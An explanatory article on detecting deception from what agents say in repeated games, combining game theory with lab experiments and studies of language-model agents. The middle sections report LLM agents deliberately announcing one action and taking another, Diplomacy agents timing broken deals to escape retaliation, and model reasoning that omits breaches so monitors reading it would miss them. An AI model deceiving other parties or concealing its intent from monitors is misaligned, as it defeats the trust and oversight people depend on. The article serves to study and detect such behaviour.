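# Detecting deception through communication in repeated multi-agent interactions

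## What does it take to catch a deceiver through what it says?

Detecting deception through communication means working out, from what an agent says over repeated interactions, whether it has cheated and is hiding it. A supplier promises a delivery, a partner reports sales, a debtor explains why a payment is late, and some of these statements are false. The listener can seldom see what the speaker is thinking or check its warehouse, but it has a growing record of words and actions. Most detection methods search that record for inconsistencies. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when talk between parties with different interests conveys information. More recently, researchers have begun to study this kind of communication by running games with AI agents built on large language models.

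In a simple example, agent B owes agent A a delivery every round. Sometimes B's equipment fails and it cannot deliver. If B is dishonest, there are also rounds in which the equipment works but B sells the goods to somebody else. In both cases, A receives no delivery and B tells A that there was an outage.

### Repeated games and what the players see

In a *repeated game* the same agents face the same strategic situation over many rounds and can respond to what happened before. How much the later rounds matter to an agent depends on its *discount factor*, written δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff one round ahead counts for δ times its face value, a payoff two rounds ahead for δ², and so on. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, use the standard formula for the total:

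(1 − δ) × (u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

Here uₜ is what the player earns in round t, minus anything it spent on watching the others, and the factor in front turns the sum into a per-round average.

An agent can only punish what it notices, so theorists sort repeated games by what the players learn about one another's actions. Under *perfect monitoring*, everyone sees exactly what everyone did. Under *imperfect public monitoring*, all players get the same noisy signal, as when competing firms see the market price but not the quantities their rivals produced. Under *private monitoring*, each agent sees only its own noisy signal. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, uses an example from George Stigler in which each firm knows only its own sales, so a bad month could be due to a rival's secret discount or to weak demand. If A and B are the only players, they share a public signal because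 both know whether the goods arrived, though only B knows the state of the equipment. The monitoring becomes private if there is a second customer, C, who sees only her own deliveries.

Private signals can prevent cooperation even when they are only slightly noisy. Wolitzky gives an example with two partners who first choose whether to cooperate and then play a second round that can go well or badly for both. The errors in their two signals are independent, and the plan is for both to cooperate. A partner who gets a bad signal assumes that the other cooperated as planned, and so concludes that the signal is wrong and that the other doesn't know about it. It then makes sense to carry on as if nothing had happened. But this means defection goes unpunished, so in any strict equilibrium (one in which each player's choice is its only best reply) both partners defect in the first round, however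 small the noise. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the complexity of such games to the players' lack of common information. Players can create some by announcing what they saw, which gives them a shared record to act on. Miyagawa and colleagues cite proofs from the late 1990s that this makes cooperation possible again under certain conditions on the signals. But because players act on the announcements, they also have a reason to falsify them.

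### Cheating, lying and deceiving

Cheating is an action that breaks an agreement or an announced commitment, while lying concerns statements and deceiving concerns beliefs. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying and deception separately. In its model, a Sender knows the state of the world, θ, and sends a message whose accepted meaning has the form "the state is in the set Θ₀". The message is true if θ is in Θ₀ and a lie otherwise. It is the whole truth if it names θ exactly.

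This definition doesn't depend on how the listener reacts or on the speaker's motive. Many philosophers add conditions, such as the requirement in the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, that the speaker intend the listener to believe the falsehood. Some evidence from ordinary usage supports Sobel. When the linguists Coleman and Kay asked people to judge eight short stories, the speaker's disbelief mattered most in whether a statement counted as a lie, although intent mattered too. Sobel's definition is convenient for anyone trying to detect lies, since they don't also have to establish that the speaker intended to deceive.

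Deception, for Sobel, depends on what else the Sender could have said. A message m is deceptive in state θ if some other message n would have left the Receiver closer to the truth, in the sense that

μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ, with p < 1.

Here μ(· | m) denotes the Receiver's beliefs after hearing m, and ρ is a belief that gives the true state zero probability. The message n must leave the true state some probability. After hearing m, the Receiver holds the beliefs that n would have produced, mixed with a belief that rules out the true state.

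Lying and deceiving can each happen without the other. A seller whose inflated claims every buyer discounts is lying but deceives nobody. Sobel recalls his 1985 model of credibility, in which a Sender with hostile interests deceives by telling the truth. Each accurate statement makes the Receiver more confident that the two want the same things, and the Sender exploits that confidence later. This is a problem for any method that scores past honesty, because a patient deceiver has a strong incentive to build a record of honesty first. A Receiver who ignores messages cannot be deceived by them, but also learns nothing from them.

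### Why talk can be worthless, and what later rounds change

B's outage claim is *cheap talk*, which Farrell (1987) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". *Disclosure* means showing evidence that the receiver can check, such as a repair log signed by the manufacturer. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of direct communication into models of disclosure, which go back to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981 and in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie, and models of cheap talk, in which they can say anything.

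Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of a job applicant, Sally, to show when talk alone conveys information. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but the employer, who must give her a demanding or an undemanding job, does not. If Sally is better off in the job that suits her ability, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

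Theorists call this outcome a *babbling equilibrium*. The speaker's words have no connection with what she knows, so the listener gains nothing by paying attention to them, and since the listener ignores them, the speaker gains nothing by choosing them carefully. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, including the friendly version of Sally's. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd in the friendly version, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. When interests conflict strongly enough, babbling is the only equilibrium. The lecture slides of MIT's *Cheap Talk* (2024) name two such cases, games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and games in which the sender wants the same response whatever the truth. A single missed delivery is the second kind. B wants A to accept the excuse whether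 or not the equipment failed, so in a one-off deal A learns nothing from the excuse.

Promises are no more informative in a single round. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Susan and Roberto run a joint enterprise in which each earns 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker earns 8 and the other earns 5. Each therefore earns more by slacking, whatever the other does. Susan's promise to work hard is not *self-committing*, because she has no reason to keep it even if Roberto believes her. It is also not *self-signaling*, because she wants him to believe it whether or not she plans to keep it.

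Repetition fixes one of these defects by giving the speaker a reason to keep its promise. Under a *trigger strategy*, both players work hard until one slacks, and then both slack in every later round. Keeping the promise yields 7 in every round. Breaking it yields 8 once and 6 ever after, for an average of 8(1 − δ) + 6δ, where δ is how much a player values the next round relative to the present one. When δ is at least 1/2, this average is no better than 7, so the player will keep its word, provided that the other can see a breach. Farrell and Rabin point out that the other defect can remain. When two firms agree to restrict output, each would like its rival to believe the offer even if it means to cheat at once. The listener can check in later rounds whether a promise was kept, but a false promise still sounds the same as a sincere one when it is made.

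### What to compare a statement with

How A can check B's statement depends on what the statement is about. A *promise* concerns B's own future action. A *report* concerns something B privately observed, such as how many orders came in. A *justification* gives a reason for a past action or a bad outcome. A can compare any of them with B's actions, B's earlier statements, or what other agents say.

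Comparing statements with actions works best for promises. Sobel's example is "I will deliver the product by Friday", which anyone can check once Friday has passed. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents in a sustainability game, comparing every intention an agent declared for its next turn with what it then did. The agents' declarations were false 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% of the time with explicit permission. Most of the false declarations were bluffs, in which an agent announced an attack and then held back, or diversions, in which it named one target and struck another. With permission, diversions doubled from 17% to 34%, but the rate at which agents declared peace and then attacked barely changed. The count includes agents that meant what they said and then changed their minds, so it probably overstates lying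 in Sobel's sense.

A listener can compare a speaker's statements with earlier ones without seeing any of the speaker's actions. If B tells A on Monday that the outage happened at noon, and on Thursday that it happened at midnight, A can tell without seeing the equipment that at least one account is wrong. But honest agents misremember, and a careful liar can keep a record of past claims to stay consistent. Other agents' statements are harder for B to control. If C, whom B supplies from the same equipment, says that her goods arrived that Monday, this casts doubt on B's account. But C may also have reasons to lie, and A cannot tell from the disagreement alone which of them to doubt.

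Justifications are the hardest statements for A to check. B gives them after the event and can fit them to whatever A has already seen, so a single claim that "there was an outage" contradicts nothing A knows. Without a log or another customer to check it against, A can only count how often B makes such claims.

### Counting excuses

Suppose that real outages stop 10% of deliveries, independently from round to round, and that an honest B claims an outage in just those rounds. A cheating B reports its real outages too and invents as many again, so it claims an outage in 20% of rounds. A begins with a 20% belief that B cheats. After one claim, Bayes' rule gives

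P(B cheats | claim) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.12 = 1/3.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. A's initial odds that B cheats are 1 to 4. A claim is twice as likely from a cheat as from an honest agent (0.20 against 0.10), so its *likelihood ratio* is 2 and each claim doubles the odds. After one, two and three claims in a row, the odds are 2 to 4, 4 to 4 and 8 to 4, which are probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. A delivery lowers the odds only slightly, because cheats also deliver most of the time. Its likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.90, or 8/9, so it takes about six deliveries to undo one claim. A delivery in the first round lowers A's belief that B cheats only from 20% to about 18%.

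A's belief about what sort of agent B is differs from its belief about whether the latest excuse is true. Half of a cheating B's claims are true, so after the first claim A should put the chance of a real outage at 5/6, even though its suspicion of B has just risen. If the equipment was in fact working, B's claim is deceptive by Sobel's definition, because A would have learned the truth from a confession but after the claim gives it a probability of only 1/6. A is deceived even though it has reasoned correctly and its beliefs are correct on average.

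At some point A has to act on its suspicion, by withholding payment or finding another supplier, so it needs a rule for deciding when to do so. Two numbers describe the rule. The *false alarm rate* is the probability that it accuses an honest agent, and the *detection power* is the probability that it accuses an agent that did cheat. The values for three rounds of deliveries are as follows.

| A accuses B if, in three rounds, B claims | False alarm rate | Detection power |
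|---|---|---|
| at least one outage | 27.1% | 48.8% |
| at least two outages | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| three outages | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The strictest rule almost never accuses an honest supplier, but it misses more than 99% of cheats. The loosest rule catches about half of the cheats but accuses more than a quarter of honest suppliers. No rule works well with only three rounds. A longer record improves both the detection rate and the false accusation rate, and how quickly it does so depends on how far apart honest suppliers and cheats are in how often they make the claim. A's initial suspicion affects its final belief but neither of these rates. If A had begun with a suspicion of 2% instead of 20%, three claims in a row would have raised it only to 14%.

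### What has to differ

All of this depends on the gap between 10% and 20%. If a cheating B claimed outages exactly as often as an honest one, and in the same pattern, every likelihood ratio would equal 1 and A's belief would stay at 20% however many rounds they played. If B's equipment is better than A thinks, B could do this by inventing just enough outages to bring the total up to 10%. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* makes the same point with fireflies. A predator imitates the mating flash of its prey, and once the prey have adjusted to this, they can infer from a flash that something is there, but the flash doesn't change the odds of it being a mate rather than a predator.

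Wolitzky uses a measure of the gap that he calls *detectability*. For each signal that others might observe, take the difference between its probability under the deviation and under honest play, square it, divide by the honest probability, and add up the results. For B's invented outages this gives 0.1²/0.1 + 0.1²/0.9 = 1/9. If B invents half as many, and so claims an outage in 15% of rounds, the figure falls to 1/36. Halving the cheating makes it four times less detectable, which favours the moderate cheat over the greedy one. Wolitzky also proves a limit on what any equilibrium can deter:

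gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs )

The variance is that of the deviator's own payoffs when everyone plays as planned. Patience helps because the first factor grows without bound as δ approaches 1. But that factor multiplies detectability, so when detectability is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and even very patient partners cannot deter an agent that gains anything by cheating.

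However, detectability depends on everything that others observe, and A can add to what is observed. If B keeps its claims to 10%, it looks honest to anyone who only counts them. Once the record also includes C's deliveries or a repair log, B has to match an honest supplier on that evidence too.

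## Does a record of kept and broken promises expose a deceiver?

Suppose A can see everything B does, including whether B's equipment is running. If B promises on Monday to deliver by Friday, A knows by Friday evening whether B kept its word, and a false excuse won't help B. If A accuses B of cheating whenever B's action differs from its promise, A will catch every breach and never accuse an honest agent. But A may still not know whether B meant to mislead it or whether the breach did any harm, and A may lose money even when it knows exactly who is cheating. Recent experiments with language-model agents contain examples of all three problems.

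### Promises and actions in full view

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five language-model agents play six games for ten rounds each. At the start of each round, every agent wrote a private plan for what it would do and what it would tell the others. The agents then announced their intended actions in a fixed order, and each saw the announcements made before its own. After all the announcements, each agent chose an action. The announcements were not binding and had no direct effect on payoffs (“cheap talk”).

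After each round, the agents saw all the announcements, actions and payoffs. Each agent gave every other agent a trust score from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through") and explained it in a sentence or two. The scores and explanations went into the prompt for the next round's plan. In the prompts that the paper prints, an agent carries over nothing else from earlier rounds, so its record of each other agent is one number and a short note.

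The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Some groups used a single model, and in others one or two agents ran on a different model from the rest. Each of the 126 set-ups was run 20 times, giving about 126,000 observations of one agent in one round. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in the single-model groups.

| Game | The choice | GPT | Claude | Llama |
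|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Order a cheap or an expensive dish when all split the bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Go out or stay home, when going is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish from a lake that collapses if the total is too high | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer at a small cost, or risk a large loss for everyone who refused | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
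| Public Goods | Put 0 to 5 tokens into a pool that grows by half and is shared equally | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | Choose an effort from 0 to 5, when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The rates run from 0%, for Claude in Weakest Link, to 98.6%, for Llama in El Farol. The paper's conclusion attributes this whole range to "the same model", but no model in its tables covers it. Llama comes closest, with a rate of 10.1% in the Tragedy of the Commons, where its agents would look reliable. Even so, each model's rate varies so much between games that a reputation earned in one is a poor guide to its behavior in another.

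Shi and colleagues also distinguish four patterns in these rates over the ten rounds. In some groups, nearly every announcement was false throughout. GPT's agents broke at least 90% of their announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma. In other groups, lying dropped sharply after the first few rounds. Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each later round. Other groups declined more gradually, as in Weakest Link, where Llama's rate fell from 72% to 10%. Shi and colleagues found a rise only for GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, from 10% to about 33%.

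Agents did not always cooperate more when their announcements became more honest. In Public Goods, GPT's rate of broken announcements fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, and Claude's fell from 100% to 8%. But GPT's agents ended up earning 5.03 each, almost exactly the 5.00 that players get when nobody contributes, so most of them were honestly announcing that they would contribute nothing. Earnings for Claude's agents rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which means they were contributing about two of their five tokens on average. The two groups would look about the same if judged only by how many promises they kept in the last round.

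### What a broken promise leaves open

The other players see an announcement and an action but not the plan behind them, so they can't tell a lie from a change of mind by the record alone. Shi and colleagues, who could read the agents' private plans, call a broken announcement premeditated if it already differed from what the agent intended to do. Almost all of GPT's broken announcements in the Diner's Dilemma were premeditated, but only 4.5% were in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In the other cases, the agents announced what they planned to do and then did something else after hearing the rest of the group.

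The record can also make an agent look more sincere than it was. In 22% of Claude's turns in El Farol, the agent announced something other than its plan and then did what it had announced. An observer would count each of these as a promise kept. Some may have been innocent, since an agent that speaks late in the order can hear a good reason to change its plan. The plans are also only text the model produced when asked for them, and may not reflect what determined its choice, so Shi and colleagues describe their figures as self-reported premeditation.

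Even a planned breach of a promise may hurt nobody. In the Diner's Dilemma, an expensive dish gives the diner 10 units of enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap one gives 5 and adds 2. Five people split the bill, so a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more units of enjoyment and pays 1.20 more, a gain of 3.80, while the other four also pay 1.20 more each. Each diner therefore does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order, but all five earn 2.00 each if they all order it and 3.00 each if they all order the cheap one.

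GPT's agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00. Llama's agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99, almost the best result available to the group. The two groups broke their announcements at nearly the same rate, 96.7% and 98.4%. The average trust scores that agents gave one another were also similar, at 1.17 for GPT and 1.07 for Llama, and Llama's was close to the lowest the scale allows. A record can distinguish these groups only if it shows whether each breach left the others better or worse off than if the speaker had kept its word. Every time a Llama agent broke its announcement by ordering the cheap dish, it saved each of its companions 1.20.

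Regular lies may not deceive anyone, as with Sobel's seller, whose inflated claims every buyer discounts. In the El Farol game, Llama's agents kept announcing that they would go to the bar and then stayed home. When a single Claude agent played with four of them, it gave them an average trust score of 1.01 in the later rounds, and over the whole game it earned 7.40 a round against their 0.04. To earn that much, it must have gone to the bar in about three rounds out of four while most of them stayed home. It may have inferred from their announcements that they would stay home, or it may have tended to go whatever they announced, but either way their lies barely reduced its earnings.

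### Knowing who lies and losing anyway

In the mixed groups, a lone Llama agent lost heavily in the Diner's Dilemma. When it announced first among four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 a round and they earned 2.37. The GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements. Llama's trust scores for them, which averaged 1.21 in the early rounds and 1.77 in the late ones, correctly identified them as liars, but it still cooperated with them. The payoffs are what one would expect if the GPT agents ordered the expensive dish in practically every round while Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds, lowering its own payoff by 3.80 each time. Llama could have guaranteed itself at least 2.00 a round by always ordering the expensive dish.

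Llama did even worse among four Claude agents, earning 0.02 a round against their 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute both results to how the models treat announcements. They argue that Llama takes an announcement as a commitment and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, whereas GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding.

This explanation doesn't fit the Claude case well. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish in essentially every round and that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 52% of rounds. But the Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements, so they must usually have told Llama that they would order the expensive dish. Llama broke 55% of its announcements. Its trust in the Claude agents rose from 2.08 to 3.27, which is reasonable as a judgement of their honesty. A monitor that ranked the five agents by broken promises would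 have flagged Llama, the only agent that was losing money.

When Llama announced last instead of first, it heard more announcements before making its own, but its earnings fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

In mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents, trust could rise without anyone being better off. Every agent earned about 2.00 a round because they all ordered the expensive dish, though about 90% of them had announced the cheap one in the first round. According to the paper, by the fourth round they were all truthfully announcing the expensive dish. The ten-round averages support this for the group with one GPT agent and four Claude agents, where the Claude agents broke 10% of their announcements, or about one round's worth. But in the group with one Claude agent and four GPT agents, the GPT agents broke 66% of their announcements and Claude broke 44%, so a lot of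 lying must have continued after the fourth round. In the group where the lying stopped, the Claude agents' trust in the GPT agent rose from 2.76 to 4.06, while everyone's earnings did not change. A high trust score therefore meant that an agent's announcements were accurate, but not that the agent was good to deal with.

These results come from three models in groups of five over ten rounds, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating the rates as estimates for deployed systems. The prompts may also have encouraged lying. The planning prompt has separate questions for what the agent will do and what it will say, and the final prompt labels the agent's choice "PRIVATE", although everyone sees it after the round. This could partly explain why so many groups began with almost entirely false announcements and then changed course. The losses also depended on the game, since a cheap order in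 the Diner's Dilemma directly benefits whoever ordered the expensive dish. In Weakest Link, where nobody profits in this way from another player's effort, a lone Llama agent earned about as much as the Claude agents in its group.

### Promises broken without comment

A monitor that can read an agent's written reasoning might catch a lie before the agent acts on it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with the same six games, gives some evidence on how well this would work. The study tested nine models in single-round games. The prompt told each model that it had publicly announced a certain action, so the models did not make their own promises. The prompt also listed the other players' announcements and asked for the model's actual choice with brief reasoning. On average, the models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios, and the rate hardly changed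 between groups of three, four and five players.

The study also sorts breaches by their effects, assuming that everyone else keeps their word. When a model could gain from a breach without making the group worse off, it chose such a breach 72.9% of the time. Across all scenarios where a model could gain from a breach that harmed the group, models chose such a breach 38.4% of the time. Less often, they broke promises in ways that left them worse off but helped the group. In the Tragedy of the Commons, for example, models frequently caught fewer fish than they had announced so that the lake would survive.

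GPT-5.1 then rated how far the reasoning behind each of 20,428 broken promises acknowledged the breach. For most models, the majority of texts scored at the low end of the scale, meaning the reasoning either didn't mention the announcement or mentioned it without noting that the action departed from it. A monitor that searched the reasoning for an intention to deceive would have missed most of these cases, while comparing the action with the promise catches all of them.

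This seems to conflict with the repeated games, where agents often stated in their private plans that they would say one thing and do another. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. An agent that has to plan its announcement and its action together will write down any gap between them. A model that is given a ready-made promise and asked for brief reasoning can work out the best action without considering the promise. It may also give little weight to a promise it never made, so the 56.6% may not apply to agents that choose their own words.

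### What punishment adds

Llama's losses show that exposing a deal-breaker does little good unless somebody acts on it. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár and colleagues, 2022) had already examined the effect of acting on it. Diplomacy is a war game for seven players, who negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so a player always finds out whether its partner kept a deal. People negotiate in free conversation, but these agents could only propose and accept agreements about which moves to make.

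Agents that always kept their agreements did better than agents that could not negotiate, but they were easy to exploit. An agent that made a deal and then chose its best move assuming its partner would comply won considerably more often than the agents that kept their agreements. The researchers therefore built two kinds of agent that responded to a breach. One stopped negotiating with the violator for the rest of the game. The other, called a sanctioning agent, also began choosing moves to reduce the violator's chances of winning. Both reduced the gain from breaking deals, and sanctioning reduced it more.

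The researchers then let a deal-breaker learn when breaking an agreement with sanctioning agents would benefit it. It kept more than 99.7% of its agreements. It broke the rest mostly late in the game, when the gain was large and the victim had little chance to retaliate, so a record of the breach was of little use. These breaches still gave it a slight advantage. Sanctioning can also harm the agent that does it, which gives each victim a reason to leave the punishing to others.

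The later experiments with language models use agents that choose their own announcements and responses. In the Diplomacy study, the designers programmed the defending agents to retaliate, so every breach had a consequence. *When Agents Lie* gave its agents the same information about breaches but let them decide how to respond, and some of them did nothing useful. They also had no way to punish only the liar, because a diner who orders the expensive dish in retaliation raises the bill for everybody at the table.

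### When a broken promise may be an accident

So far, any agent that broke a promise did so by choice. If B's equipment sometimes fails, A can see that the goods haven't arrived but not whether B tried to send them. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues reproduced this problem in a laboratory experiment with 312 people at the University of Nottingham (*Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, 2016). The participants played in pairs, and after each round the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. Each round, both players chose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3 points in the low-return version of the game or 4 in the high-return version. Defecting changed neither player's score.

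With probability 1/8, the computer carried out the opposite of what a player had chosen. Players knew this probability, and they saw their partner's actual action but not what the partner had chosen. In half of the sessions, they also had to send the message "I chose A" (cooperate) or "I chose B" (defect). They sent it from the same screen on which they made their choice, so it could not influence the partner's choice in that round. The message mainly served as a justification afterwards. If a player's action came out as a defection, "I chose A" meant that the computer was to blame.

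How far a partner should believe this depends on how often people lie. In the high-return sessions, players chose to cooperate and said so in 44% of rounds. In about 22% they chose to defect and claimed to have cooperated. When a defection came with the message "I chose A", the probability that it was an accident was therefore roughly

(0.44 × 1/8) / (0.44 × 1/8 + 0.22 × 7/8) ≈ 0.22.

By the paper's count, 24% of excuses were true in the high-return sessions. Only 8% were true in the low-return sessions, where participants cooperated less and lied more.

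### Why the same message works in one game and not in the other

The returns to cooperation determine whether a player who claims good intentions has a reason to have them. Suppose both players use a trigger strategy. With noise, accidents set off the permanent punishment too. In the low-return version, a player earns 0.875 points on average in a round in which both try to cooperate, and both actions come out as intended with probability 49/64. Once both have switched to defecting, errors still produce a little accidental cooperation, worth 1 point in total over the rest of the game. The value V of following the strategy is then given by

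V = 0.875 + 7/8 × (49/64 × V + 15/64 × 1),

so V is about 3.27. A player who defects in the current round and then returns to the strategy can expect about 3.47. The trigger strategy therefore cannot sustain cooperation, and "I chose A" comes from somebody with a good reason to have chosen B. In the high-return version the same calculation gives 6.54 for following the strategy and 5.43 for defecting, so a player who expects the partner to cooperate has a reason to do so as well.

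If the players could believe each other's messages, they could ignore accidents, and cooperation would be worth 7 points even in the low-return version. But a player who believes every message never punishes anyone who claims to have cooperated, so a partner who defected in every round and blamed the computer each time could expect 19 points. Listeners have to doubt the excuse to some extent, or defecting and blaming the computer becomes the best strategy.

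The players' behaviour fits this analysis fairly well. In the high-return version, messages raised cooperation from 47% to 60% in the first round and from 33% to 44% over all rounds. In the low-return version, cooperation fell from 39% to 28% in the first round and from 25% to 21% overall. The evidence for the decline is weaker, because the first-round drop is only marginally significant and the overall drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.313). The abstract of the published article, *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg, 2017), states without qualification that communication reduced overall cooperation when returns were low, which is a stronger claim than the working paper's figures support.

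Players lied in 22% of their messages when returns were high and in 32% when they were low. Nearly everyone lied at least once (92% and 98% of players), but more than half lied in at most 30% of their messages. In almost all of the lies, players claimed to have cooperated when they had defected. In both versions, players who defected admitted it about 60% of the time, even though they could send the cooperative message "I chose A" for free. Fewer than half admitted it the first time they defected.

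### How much an excuse is worth

Players considered their partner's record when deciding whether to forgive. The table shows how often they chose to cooperate after a partner's defection, depending on what the partner said about it and what had happened in the previous round.

| The partner's last two rounds | High return | Low return |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, then defected and claimed to have cooperated | 52% | 31% |
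| Cooperated, then defected and admitted it | 32% | 14% |
| Defected twice and claimed both times to have cooperated | 16% | 7% |

When a partner with a good record defected, players forgave about 20 percentage points more often if the partner claimed it was an accident than if the partner admitted the defection. After a second such claim in a row, players were less forgiving than they were towards a partner who had defected once and admitted it.

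When accidents happen in one round out of eight, it is sensible to excuse a single mismatch between a partner's claim and the observed action, and to accuse after two in a row. A player who always tries to cooperate has two accidents in a row with probability 1/64, or 1.6%. A player who always defects and claims otherwise produces two mismatches in a row with probability 49/64, or 77%. So a listener who follows this rule rarely accuses an honest partner and soon catches a habitual liar. Arechar and colleagues estimate that strategies of this type, which let one or two mismatches pass and then punish, account for 56% of play in the high-return version of the game and 31% in the low-return one.

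The test is much weaker against someone who lies occasionally, as most of the players did. A player who cooperates honestly in seven rounds out of eight and lies in the eighth produces a mismatch in about 22% of rounds, compared with 12.5% for a player who never lies. For the occasional liar, the probability of two mismatches in a row is less than 5%. Since games lasted eight rounds on average, most partners of such a player would never have had enough evidence to make an accusation.

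Arechar and colleagues estimate how forgiving an excuse affected earnings for players in the high-return version who always opened by cooperating and saying so. These players tended to be lenient when a partner's first action came out as a defection with a cooperative message attached. They went on to earn 0.18 points a round less than other players in the same position if the partner had lied, and 0.30 more if the defection had been an accident. They met 33 liars and 20 partners who had defected by accident, so the losses and gains almost exactly cancelled. The estimate is rough because there were so few cases, but it shows how the gains from forgiveness can offset the losses even when most excuses are false.

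Being exposed didn't always make lying unprofitable. In the low-return version, players whose behaviour best matched always defecting while claiming to cooperate earned 0.39 points a round, more than users of any other strategy the researchers identified. Players who always defected and admitted it earned 0.25. In the high-return version, the constant liars earned 0.99, while the best performers earned 1.14 by cooperating until their partner had broken promises in two consecutive rounds. The researchers inferred these strategies from noisy behaviour, and the strategies fail to predict about a quarter of the players' choices, so small differences in earnings mean little.

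### Talking before acting

The players in Arechar and colleagues' experiment could comment on a choice but not discuss what to do next. *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2018) compared different forms of communication under perfect, imperfect public, and private monitoring. In all three cases, communication raised efficiency, the share of possible joint earnings that the players obtained.

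The article's published version, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), attributes part of the benefit of talking before play to reduced *strategic uncertainty*, a player's doubt about what the other will do even when both would gain by cooperating. Arechar and colleagues give the same explanation for why messages succeeded in their high-return version, where cooperating is profitable with a cooperative partner but risky if half of the other players always defect. Talk can therefore support cooperation without helping players detect deception.

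Under perfect monitoring, a conversation at the start was enough for cooperation to last. When the signals were noisy, cooperation remained stable only if players could talk before every round. After a bad signal, a player may wonder what the other player did, and can't find out from an agreement made at the start. With private signals, the other player may not even know that anything went wrong.

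## How can comparing reports reveal a secret cheat, and which agent lied?

In Stigler's example of private monitoring, a firm with poor sales one month can't tell whether the cause is a rival's secret discount or weak demand. *On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) shows that when two such firms have agreed to charge a high price, they can detect secret discounts by telling each other how their sales went, even though neither can check the other's report.

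### Matching two private reports

At the end of each round, both firms simultaneously announce whether their sales were "high" or "low". "High" means above a firm's median sales when both charge the agreed price, so an honest firm uses each word half the time. The agreement continues until the two reports differ, after which both firms cut their prices and never cooperate again.

This rule treats two reports of a bad month the same as two reports of a good month, so a firm gains nothing by exaggerating. The firms have to announce at the same time, because a cheat that heard the other firm's report first could copy it.

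The test depends on the two firms' sales moving together when their prices are equal. In the 2016 model, this comes from random variation in customers' search costs, as Awaya and Krishna explain in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (2019). When prices are the same, customers have no reason to shop around, so both firms' sales rise and fall with total demand. When one firm cheats by charging less, some customers search for the better price, and their number varies from month to month. In months when more customers search, the cheat sells more and its rival sells less. The cheat therefore can't reliably infer its rival's sales from its own, so it can't be sure which word to say.

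### How often honest reports match

In the model, the logarithms of the two firms' sales follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Measure each firm's figure from its median, scale it to a standard deviation of 1, and call the results X₁ and X₂. Two independent standard normal variables, Z₁ and Z₂, are enough to construct them:

X₁ = Z₁ and X₂ = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × Z₂

Now plot (Z₁, Z₂) as a point on a plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. X₁ is positive on one side of a line through the origin and X₂ is positive on one side of another, and these lines cross at an angle of arccos(ρ). The reports differ when the point falls in one of the two wedges where X₁ and X₂ have opposite signs. Together the wedges take up 2 arccos(ρ) of the full circle of 2π, which gives

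P(reports match) = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = arccos(−ρ)/π.

If the two firms' sales were unrelated, their reports would match half the time. With ρ = 0.9 they match 85.6% of the time. The other 14.4% of the time, the mismatch is a false alarm, so two firms that neither cheat nor lie can expect their agreement to collapse after about seven rounds.

Suppose a secret discount lowers the correlation to 0.6, and sales are so noisy that the discount hardly changes how often the rival's sales fall below the median. The cheat can't make the reports match more often by lying, because high sales of its own still make it more likely than not that the rival's were high too. Its best report is therefore the truth, but the chance of a mismatch still doubles, from 14.4% to 29.5%.

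### Why a weak test can still deter

When sales are less noisy, the cheat can also limit its risk of exposure by always reporting "low", whatever it sold. Its discount takes customers from the rival, so the rival's sales fall below the old median more than half the time, and the two reports match in more than half of all rounds. The cheat can therefore keep its chance of exposure in any single round below one half, however deep the discount.

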